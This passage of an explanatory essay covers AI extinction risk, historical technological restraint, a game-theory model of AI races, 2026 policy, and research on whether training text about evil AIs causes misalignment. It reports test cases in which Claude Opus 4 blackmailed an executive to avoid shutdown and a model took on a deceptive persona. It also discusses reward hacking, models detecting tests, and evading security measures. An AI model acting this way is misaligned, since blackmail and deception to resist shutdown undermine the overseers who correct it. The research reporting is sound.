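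These examples show the influence of scientists' and campaigners' warnings more than that of fiction. Von der Leyen echoed a statement signed by leading AI researchers. Bareis and colleagues are less convincing when they count the investor Marc Andreessen among those who moved extinction fears to the centre of American policy, since he has publicly ridiculed those fears.

The record shows that such stories have led to much more attention than preparation. *Contagion* and *WarGames* are the films most likely to have led to preparation, and in both cases the viewer had the power to act and an obvious thing to do. Hancock could order more vaccine, and Reagan could ask a general, who could ask people who had studied the problem for years. Even then, much of the work would probably have happened without the film.

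AI extinction risk has no obvious remedy comparable to a vaccine. Governments could require tests of AI systems, restrict the most powerful ones or try to get ahead of their rivals, and readers can find support for any of these responses in the same story. Most seem to choose the one they already favoured, as both sides of the nuclear arms debate did after *The Day After*.

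## Can the world decline to build it?

One remedy is not to build the machine, as Steven Pinker advised. This works only if everyone able to build it holds back, including people who think it is safe. *Technological restraint*, a decision not to develop or use a feasible and tempting technology, is more common than many people assume. But the people who held back in the past usually had less to gain than AI developers do.

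### The clones nobody made

In 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, and many people expected human clones to follow. A physicist, two fertility doctors and a religious group called the Raëlians all announced plans to clone a person. The Raëlians later claimed to have produced 14 cloned babies but didn't allow independent tests.

In *Human reproductive cloning* (2020), the Stanford law professor Henry Greely wrote that scientists had known how to clone human embryos for nearly seven years, and that as far as he knew nobody had tried to turn one into a baby. A Chinese team had cloned monkeys, but needed about 80 embryos to get two live births.

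Laws explain only part of this. Many countries ban human cloning, but others never have. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) describes how the United Nations tried for four years to agree on a binding treaty and failed, mainly because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the UN settled for a vague, non-binding declaration, with 84 countries in favour, 34 against and 37 abstaining. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, then discussed a treaty for years without producing one.

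Greely calls the absence of attempts to clone a human "a real mystery". One likely reason is that there was little to gain. Researchers found an easier way to make stem cells that match a patient, which removed much of the medical case for cloning embryos. A cloned child has no military use, and a country that refuses to clone children doesn't fall behind one that does.

### The Asilomar pause

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments in gene splicing, which joins DNA from different organisms. They worried that the experiments might make a harmless microbe cause a new disease. Paul Berg, one of the group, recalls in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that many scientists objected but that the pause was "universally observed". In 1975, researchers from around the world met lawyers, officials and journalists at the Asilomar conference centre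 in California, and concluded that the work should resume under strict guidelines.

Berg says that *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's story about a deadly microbe from space, added to public fear. Scientists have since done hundreds of millions of these experiments, and Berg knew of no documented harm to public health. The pause was a precaution against a danger that turned out to be slight or imaginary. It did little to hold back the field, since it lasted less than a year and research flourished afterwards.

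Asilomar is good evidence that researchers can pause work while they check whether it is dangerous, but weaker evidence that they can give it up. Alexander Capron, who attended, recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that fear of the dangers prompted the meeting, but most people there were more excited about getting on with the research.

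Berg doubted that the Asilomar method would succeed with later controversies. At Asilomar, the scientists raised the alarm about their own work and reached an agreement before a determined opposition had formed. Later disputes often involved economic self-interest and deep moral disagreement, and both are now common in AI.

### A treaty without inspectors

The United States renounced offensive biological weapons in November 1969 and then destroyed its stocks. A treaty banning these weapons followed in 1972. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar, writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that a British draft of the treaty had included on-site inspections and a ban on research. American and Soviet negotiators removed both.

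At the end of 1971, with the treaty nearly ready, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their own programme. It eventually had 40 to 50 facilities and could have produced thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to start. Its scientists also set out to use the new molecular genetics, the field that Berg and his colleagues were trying to make safe. Berg's word "universally" can therefore apply only to laboratories whose work outsiders could see.

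In late 1989 the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. American and British officials then raised the matter with Moscow as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and kept denying that it existed.

The United States also made its restraint harder to believe. After 1969, US agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that a secret American programme was continuing. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that this didn't influence the decision to cheat. But a country that gives up a weapon usually wants its rivals to know, and this deception could only have encouraged the Soviet Union to keep its own.

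### Technologies left on the shelf

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, thinks people greatly overestimate how hard economic forces push technology forward. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that fear or ethics have held back, including nuclear power, genetic modification and recreational drugs. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also recommends science fiction as a way to slow dangerous AI, and believes it has helped several times before.

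Her research group collects cases of what it calls resisted technological temptations. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as situations in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from three:

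- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet artificially could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, but scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments.
- **Nuclear power.** Some countries have banned or obstructed it, at a cost that can reach tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.
- **Human challenge trials.** Researchers could have deliberately infected volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines, which might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month.

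These examples show that social disapproval, backed by regulation, can hold back something extremely valuable. They also show that such restraint can be a mistake, as Korzekwa thinks current nuclear safety rules are. His main doubt about the evidence is that much of the benefit, such as a cooler planet, would have gone to the public, whereas AI companies can profit by selling what they build.

Extinction also differs from the harms in these cases because it would kill the developers along with everyone else. Self-interest would be enough to make a developer stop if they were convinced of the danger. Developers who don't believe in the danger would still be tempted to continue.

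Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, mentioned in an online discussion that he has gathered a longer list of about 160 candidate cases. He describes some of them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. For centuries, English investors neglected mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

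Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because weapons that were never built are much less well known than those that were. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. His warning is fair, but his own list is biased because it includes only successes. Without a matching list of dangerous technologies that people built anyway, nobody can work out how often restraint succeeds. In many of his cases, the reasons for restraint also had little to do with danger. Maas himself mentions high costs, bureaucratic infighting and political instability.

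### How AI compares

| | Profit | Military value | Can outsiders see it? | Who could do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human cloning** | Small | None | A laboratory is easy to hide, a child less so | Many laboratories |
| **Gene splicing in 1974** | Small at first, huge later | Some | Mostly, because scientists published their work | A small research field |
| **Biological weapons** | None | Some, but less for a country with nuclear weapons | Hardly at all | Many governments |
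| **Advanced AI** | Very large | Very large | They can see the data centres but not what the computers are doing | A few companies |

Judged by profit and military value, AI is the hardest of these cases for restraint. It is also the only one in which the same product earns money and strengthens armies, so companies and governments both have reasons to keep building it. According to Maas, past restraint was easier when a technology took years to develop before it earned anything, or when a single institution controlled it. AI earns money at every stage of development, and rival companies are building it.

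AI development is easier to hide than nuclear power but harder to hide than biological weapons. Korzekwa points out that anyone can soon tell when a company is building a nuclear power station, but a data centre training a powerful AI may look much like one updating a search engine. To tell the difference, inspectors would need access to the computers or to records of what they were running.

The small number of developers is the most hopeful entry in the table. Training the most advanced systems takes so much money and so many specialised chips that governments could, for now, meet with all the important developers at once. But a ban on AI might have to work better than past bans. Korzekwa notes that two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so stopping half of them removes about half the risk. But if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, stopping all but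 one developer might achieve very little.

### A game for two developers

People often describe AI development as an arms race, in which each side has to build because the other might. A simple game shows when that is true. Two developers each decide whether to build a superintelligence, and the table gives one developer's payoff if there is no disaster:

| | The other refrains | The other builds |
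|---|---|---|
| **This developer refrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **This developer builds** | 5 | 1 |

If anyone builds, there is also a probability *p* of a disaster, which replaces every payoff with −100.

Suppose first that the other developer refrains. Refraining is then worth 3, and building is worth

5(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 5 − 105*p*

Building is better if 5 − 105*p* is more than 3, which means that *p* is below 2/105, or about 1.9 percent.

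If the other developer builds, refraining is worth −100*p*, because the disaster can happen anyway, and building is worth (1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 1 − 101*p*. Building is better by 1 − *p*, which is above zero unless disaster is certain.

If *p* is below 1.9 percent, each developer does better by building, regardless of what the other does. Both therefore build and expect at most 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is what people usually mean by an arms race.

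Above 1.9 percent, each developer wants to do whatever the other does. Grace found the same pattern in a similar game with a 50 percent chance of doom. Both developers refraining is now a stable outcome, but so is both building, and which one they reach depends on how much they trust each other. If *q* is the probability that the other developer will refrain, refraining is the better choice when

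*q* > (1 − *p*) / (104*p* − 1)

If *p* is 2 percent, a developer has to be at least 91 percent sure of the other developer. The required confidence falls to 23 percent if *p* is 5 percent, and to about 10 percent if *p* is 10 percent.

Belief in the danger therefore makes developers want to refrain from building and reduces how much they need to trust their rivals. Verification provides that trust, but neither belief nor verification is enough alone. A developer that puts *p* at 1 percent will build even if inspectors prove that its rival has stopped, unless a government adds a penalty that changes the payoffs. A developer that puts *p* at 2 percent will build unless it can be nearly certain that its rival has stopped.

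The developers may also disagree about the danger. If one puts it at 1 percent, it builds. Another that puts it at 50 percent then expects −50 if it refrains, because the first will build anyway, and −49.5 if it builds, so it builds too.

That odd result depends on assuming that a second superintelligence adds no danger. In *Intelligence Rising*, the role-playing game about an AI race, every team that deploys a system has to roll for safety. If each AI in the two-developer game likewise has an independent probability *p* of causing disaster, joining a rival who is already building is worthwhile only when *p* is below 1/101, or about 1 percent. Above 1.9 percent, not building is better whatever the rival does. People who say they have to race because others are racing are assuming, usually without saying so, that their own system adds almost no risk.

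The payoffs are invented too, and the conclusions depend on them. If a disaster is worth −10,000 instead of −100, the threshold falls from 1.9 percent to 0.02 percent. Real developers can also talk, watch each other over many rounds, and choose how to divide their effort between speed and safety.

Grace built a model that includes this last choice. In one example, an unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and half the benefit of a developer's safety work passes to the rival. In this case, the developer does best by putting everything into safety and letting the rival win, because the rival's AI is then much safer. Grace says her models probably aren't very good. They are still enough to show that a reckless rival doesn't automatically make racing sensible.

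### The unmarked threshold

In the game, building a superintelligence is a single deliberate act, but real developers may not know which act it is. A scientist who implants a cloned embryo in a womb knows what they are doing, whereas an AI developer trains a model somewhat better than the last one and finds out afterwards what it can do. There is no agreed way to measure where superintelligence begins or where a system becomes too dangerous to control, so a developer could cross either threshold without noticing.

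Developing AI in small steps makes this problem worse. Suppose each new model has a 0.5 percent chance of causing disaster. A developer who judges each model separately would build every one, because 0.5 percent is well below the 1.9 percent threshold. But the total risk is about 5 percent after ten models (1 − 0.995^10) and nearly 10 percent after twenty, far more than the developer would have accepted in a single decision.

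Developers can test a model before they release it, and if progress is gradual, each model gives some warning about the next. But nobody can observe a dangerous ability until somebody has created it, so waiting for proof of danger could mean building the dangerous system first. A model that has learned to produce answers its graders approve of may also pass the tests even if it is dangerous.

A ban could set its limit early, on something people can measure. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Inspectors can count chips, so this kind of rule is enforceable. But it would also restrict much harmless work, and regulators would have to lower the limit as researchers learned to do more with fewer chips. A law that bans "superintelligence"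 avoids those problems, but a court would have to decide whether a system qualifies, possibly after a company has built it.

### Where things stand

Many leading AI companies say they want to build superintelligence within the next decade, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 70,000 people have signed the statement.

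The signatories are an unusual mix. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counts five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time among them. The Future of Life Institute also lists former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The signatories ask for a limit on building, but their statement has no legal force and doesn't explain who would decide that scientists agree.

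In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill would limit building, at least in the United States, but Congress hasn't passed it.

Public opinion gives such proposals some support. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In the November midterms, voters also helped pass 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres. Those votes are weak evidence of concern about extinction, because people may object to a data centre for its noise or its effect on their electricity bills. The measures also limit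 building only in the places that adopted them, so a company can build elsewhere.

The White House prefers to manage AI development. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord isn't mainly about machines that surpass people. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

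The signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) says the White House is considering making the framework binding. Even if it does, the framework would govern how companies check their systems without limiting what they may build. The auditors could still help verify a later agreement, but a rival in another country has little reason to trust an auditor chosen by the company being audited.

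Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without explaining them, while China's account called for AI to remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, though neither government put this in writing (Voice of America, November 2026). Such a rule would address the mistake in *Colossus* and *The Terminator*, where people hand nuclear weapons to a machine. It wouldn't stop either country from building a superintelligence, and without inspections neither could check that the other was following the rule.

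### Would a halt be wise?

Nate Soares wants an international halt. He expects a superintelligence to kill everyone, so he thinks no country would benefit from building one first. On that view, the two-developer game has a very high *p*, and a government that understood its own interests would want to stop as long as its rivals did.

Michael Vermeer, of the RAND extinction study, doesn't want to give up the benefits of AI. Governments could instead watch for the four capabilities on his team's list while development continues. This would keep the medical and economic gains, but it relies on people recognising the warning signs in time, which is uncertain because the threshold is unmarked.

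A rough calculation shows how much the disagreement depends on probabilities. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that a superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, so each year of delay loses 60 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0075). Soares would expect a well-enforced halt to lower it by far more than that. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.5 percent should reject even a one-year halt that eliminated it, unless they also care about the generations who would never be born.

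Many sceptics of a moratorium doubt that it would lower the risk at all. Some argue that careful developers would stop and reckless ones would take the lead. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* offers some evidence against this from medicine. Russia and China loosened their rules and approved COVID-19 vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West. AI methods probably spread more easily than vaccine expertise, though, so careful developers might not keep their lead through a long pause.

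Another objection is that slow, continuous progress might be safer than a halt followed by a sudden jump. If chips keep improving during a halt, developers could train much more powerful systems as soon as it ends, and people would have less time to notice problems between one model and the next. This objection is strong against a short pause that covers only training, but weaker against a halt that also restricts chips, or one that continues until researchers can show that a system is safe.

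Some people also fear that a long halt would need an oppressive government to watch every computer. *Muddling Along* replies that ordinary institutions have restrained nuclear power and geoengineering for decades. Those examples are reassuring about national regulation, but neither required rival powers to inspect each other's most valuable industry.

Governments could prepare for a halt without committing to one. They could track advanced chips, work out how to inspect large data centres without stealing their secrets, and decide in advance which discoveries would make them stop. Vermeer's approach needs many of the same preparations, because a government that sees a warning sign has to be able to act on it. These preparations would take years, so governments that wait for a warning before starting them may be unable to stop in time.

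## Do stories about hostile machines make the danger worse?

Companies train AI systems on enormous amounts of text, including a century of stories about machines that turn on their makers. Some researchers worry that the systems learn from those stories how an AI is supposed to behave. An older complaint is that engineers read the stories too, and sometimes treat a dystopia as a list of things to build. Either way, a warning would help bring about what it describes, the opposite of Brin's self-preventing prophecy.

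### How a model could learn the part

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. To predict a detective novel well, it has to learn how detectives talk and what they do when they find a body. It can likewise learn what "an AI" tends to do when someone threatens to unplug it.

Developers then train the model further to answer as a helpful assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes one theory of this process, the persona selection model. On this theory, pretraining teaches the model many characters, and the later training brings out and refines one of them. In a situation that the later training didn't cover, the model might fall back on another character. If it faced a shutdown, for example, it might act like HAL, the most famous AI character in that situation.

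Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, meaning that an AI misbehaves because its training data led it to predict that AIs will misbehave. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* gives a harmless example of the mechanism. Researchers trained a model on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it combined the two facts and answered in German.

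Something similar happened while Anthropic was training Claude 4, a commercial model. The model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's published research, and Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove that persona. This is probably the clearest real case of an AI copying a bad example, but the example came from research transcripts, not a novel.

Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who studies the problem, told Transformer that much of the AI misbehaviour seen so far looks suspiciously like what people had already described online. He said the writers may have been right, researchers may look only for what they expect, or the writing may have caused the behaviour. The coffee robot is a reason to take seriously the possibility that the writers were right, since it would resist being switched off even without exposure to science fiction. Turner thinks such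 writing probably can cause misbehaviour, but he called the problem "pretty hypothetical".

### Four versions of one model

Separating these explanations requires changing a model's training text while keeping everything else the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models from scratch, at a cost of about $35,000 each. The models have 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so they are far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

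The team trained one version on ordinary web text and another on web text with material about AI filtered out. They trained a third on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents in which AIs misbehave, and a fourth on the ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs behave well. The invented documents made up about 1 percent of the training data and included research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film summaries.

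The team then made each model choose between a misaligned action and an aligned one in thousands of situations. Another AI had written the situations from texts on AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In one, the model must decide whether to make its successor loyal to itself, as Agent-4 does in that story. The team wrote no matching documents for about a third of the situations, to see whether the lessons carried over to new ones.

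The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action. The last column gives the results after further training, when the team had also told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| | Matching questions | New questions | Matching questions, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary text** | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| **Text about AI filtered out** | 31% | 22% | 28% |
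| **Documents about bad AIs added** | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| **Documents about good AIs added** | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Training text about AI clearly affects how a model behaves, because the model trained on filtered data chose the misaligned action less often. But this doesn't show that fiction was to blame. The filter flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, including general discussion of AI, some of it factual, as well as fiction with hostile non-human characters such as HAL.

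The documents about bad AIs raised misaligned choices by a surprisingly small six percentage points on the matching questions and not at all on the new ones. After further training, the model trained on these documents did better than the one trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in later training, much as a parent can more easily forbid lying to a child who knows what a lie is.

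The timing makes a big difference, though. When the team saved the documents about bad AIs for the last stages of pretraining, misaligned choices on the matching questions rose to 67 percent or more. After further training, the rate was still about 42 percent, compared with 34 percent for a model trained on ordinary text. Stories about killer robots are normally scattered throughout a model's training data, so the milder result is probably closer to real life. A company that happened to put a lot of such text at the end might get the worse result.

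The documents about good AIs had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to new questions. Some of the improvement may come from how closely the documents resembled the test. The experiment also measures only which of two options a small model picks, and choosing an answer is much easier than carrying out a plan. The team could afford to train each version only once.

### The blackmail tests

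Anthropic had already seen a much more capable model misbehave in a test. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4, while monitoring a made-up company's email, found that an executive named Kyle Johnson was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. In this kind of test, the model sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown.

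Anthropic had designed the test so that the models had "no other way to achieve their goals", according to a company explanation quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. The company said the models preferred ethical methods when these were available. Willison (2026) also quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the point was to get results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers. The test was therefore partly a cautionary tale, in which Claude played a hostile machine like HAL.

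Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues think the model treated it as one. Their study *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, considers three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded it, training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect, or the safety training might have had gaps, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

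They now think gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. In the blackmail test, it worked as an agent that could read and send email. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. This suggests that the safety training influenced how the model behaved as Claude more than how it behaved as other characters.

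Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about other AIs from science fiction stories. But they didn't trace the blackmail to any particular text or train a model without science fiction to see whether it would still blackmail.

Instead they tried adding better examples, training experimental models on invented stories about AIs that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the principles it wants Claude to follow. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations, so the models had learned something more general than how to pass the test.

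This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but much weaker evidence that stories caused the bad behaviour. A remedy can work without reversing the cause, as aspirin does for headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin.

Another result in the same study fits the explanation based on gaps better than the one based on science fiction, because the training worked without requiring the model to unlearn a villainous character. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of practice on scenarios very like the tests. Much of the benefit came from having Claude first rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved in 19 percent of the tests instead of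 about 1 percent.

The press reported a simpler story. Leistner's (2026) Euronews article was titled *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) took the same line. Anthropic had encouraged this in a post on X, quoted by Leistner, where it wrote that it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". But "internet text" includes news reports and research papers as well as novels, and that sentence omits the gaps in Anthropic's own training.

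Futurism's *Blame Game* accused Anthropic of blaming humanity for its product's behaviour. That complaint is fair for the post on X but less so for the technical study, which puts most of the responsibility on the company's safety training.

### Whether the lesson lasts

Critics told the AI Futures Project that its story *AI 2027* might cause what it warned about. The group's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, came out before Tice and colleagues' study. In it, the group argued that later training matters far more than pretraining, noting that Claude was trained on a great deal of text about the Terminator and doesn't behave like it. The group also expected companies to devote a growing share of their computing power to later training, which would further dilute the influence of stories.

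In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested part of this on three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Researchers trained one copy on some of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AIs, another on some of their documents about bad AIs, and the third on neither. All three then went through the training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning that modern systems receive, but no safety training.

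The copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, though their scores were closer together. The difference mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. The copy trained on text about good AIs did better on a blackmail test, but the one trained on text about bad AIs did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Their average scores were about the same when they worked as agents.

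Both copies trained on extra documents did at least as well as the third on every chat test. The OpenAI researchers suggest that training on documents about misbehaviour of any kind may make it easier for a model to learn to avoid it. They also mention the less comforting possibility that such a model is simply better at detecting tests. They used 340 million tokens of documents and say this may have been too few.

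Kutasov and colleagues found, by contrast, that the benefit of their documents survived reinforcement learning. The two results may be compatible, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers, which didn't favour any particular moral behaviour.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when later training pushes the other way. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair set of rules called the Charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the Charter and the cheapest choice always agreed. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90 percent of the time.

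The team then repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, changed to favour the cheapest crew over the Charter. The model followed the Charter only 13 percent of the time. When asked, it still described the rules correctly and endorsed them.

This result suggests that a small amount of later training can wipe out the effects of both dark and bright stories, which is reassuring about the dark ones but worrying about the bright ones. It also suggests that asking a model about its values is a poor way to find out which lesson it kept. The experiment used a simple invented task, and Baines and colleagues expect that AI companies have better methods than theirs. But *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) provides similar evidence. It trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating, as compatible with good behaviour. The documents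 were meant to keep a model that later learned to cheat from becoming misaligned in other ways, but they failed to do so.

### The characters a model copies

*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer than any of these experiments to showing novelists which stories to worry about. It trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking each other for advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice while staying friendly. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations in which the user turned rude, and never when the user stayed polite.

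These stories contained no robots or AIs, so removing every killer machine from a model's training data wouldn't remove all the bad examples. The researchers also found that a model copies some characters more than others. In one experiment, helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another. The model showed the helpful characters' habit about 50 percent of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10 percent. It seems to learn most from characters who resemble the assistant it already plays.

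If that holds for ordinary fiction, the Terminator is a less dangerous example than its fame suggests, because a silent, armed killer has little in common with a chatbot. HAL is a more dangerous example because it is polite, competent and eager to help until the crew discuss disconnecting it, much like the character in the 100 stories.

That is still far from certain. The researchers trained a finished model on a small set of stories that all made the same point, whereas in pretraining, stories about HAL are mixed in with billions of other pages. The AI Futures Project calls any single story "a drop in the ocean", and some arithmetic supports this. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens on bad AIs in the main stage of pretraining, as much text as 38,000 such novels. The effect was six percentage points on some questions and nothing on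 others.

### Builders who copy the dystopia

In a 2021 tweet, the comedy writer Alex Blechman joked about a company that builds a machine called the Torment Nexus despite the warning in a novel called *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. The joke spread because people thought the company resembled real ones.

In a 2023 talk, "We're Sorry We Created the Torment Nexus", the British novelist Charles Stross argued that several of the richest people in technology grew up on old science fiction and are now spending their fortunes to make it real. He thinks this is a terrible way to choose projects, because the writers were trying to entertain readers and sell books, and seldom asked whether anyone should build what they described. They also borrowed heavily from earlier writers, so the ideas billionaires are now pursuing may already have been old when they read them as children.

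Stross is surely right that these people read the books, and some of them say so. But many of their favourite projects, such as colonies on Mars, come from hopeful stories. Those projects show that fiction can inspire people. The Torment Nexus is about a narrower case, in which a reader copies the machine from a cautionary story and ignores the warning.

The metaverse is a better example. Neal Stephenson coined the word in *Snow Crash* (1992), a satire in which people escape into a virtual world because companies and gangsters have carved up the real one. In 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta and set out to build a metaverse, and has since lost tens of billions of dollars on the project. A company would probably have built a profitable product without the novel, but a product that few customers want needs another explanation. Fiction may be part of it, though companies also misjudge their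 customers for other reasons.

For AI, the strongest testimony is about nonfiction warnings. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had possibly done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he was in a good position to know.

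There is very little evidence beyond such anecdotes. People find these examples by looking back for a book that resembles a product, and nobody keeps a list of the fictional machines that engineers read about but didn't build. Tice and colleagues could train a model on text that excluded HAL, but researchers can't raise a few hundred engineers without science fiction to see what they build. It would be more practical to ask engineers, before their projects succeed or fail, what inspired them, then compare their answers with those of engineers on similar projects.

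Even a good study would probably find that fiction has a modest effect on AI today, because companies and governments have enough reasons to build it without a film suggesting the idea. Fiction could have mattered more in the early years, when the field had no money and a few enthusiasts kept it going. It also offers little technical help, since no film explains how to build Skynet.

### Fewer dark stories or more good ones

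Asking writers to stop would be the worst remedy. Models can already be trained on thousands of stories about bad AIs, so a new one adds almost nothing, and we would lose whatever good such stories do by getting people to prepare. The request would also have to cover research papers, since Claude 4 picked up its deceptive persona from them, and safety researchers need to read each other's work.

AI companies are better placed to act because they choose their models' training data and could filter out stories about hostile machines. Tice and colleagues found that filtering reduced misaligned choices, but adding documents about good AIs to unfiltered text worked much better, and doing both was only slightly better than that. The model trained on filtered text also scored worse on a personality test for traits such as psychopathy, perhaps because it had learned little about how an AI should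 behave.

Filtering makes more sense for text about how people catch misbehaving AIs. Alek Westover, of the safety group Redwood Research, told Transformer that a model that hasn't read about security measures would have to work out for itself how to get around them, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people notice. This argument holds even if self-fulfilling misalignment is unimportant.

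Companies could instead label stories about harmful AIs as bad examples and train the model not to imitate them. Transformer reports that a filter has to catch about 90 percent of the problem text to work, whereas a model that learns from labels may recognise bad examples that nobody labelled.

The most popular proposal is to add large numbers of stories about good AIs, but the kind of story matters a lot. Tice and colleagues also tried ordinary fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, which worked much less well than documents about AIs in dangerous situations. They point out that a novel spends most of its words on scenery, plot and other characters. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with stories that describe what the AI is thinking and why it acts as it does, though they aren't sure which part of their approach made the difference.

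In many of the documents that worked best for Tice and colleagues, the AI considers doing something harmful and decides against it. A writer could therefore keep the danger in the story and still give a model a good example to follow. In *2001*, for example, HAL could consider killing the crew but decide to tell them the truth about the mission instead.

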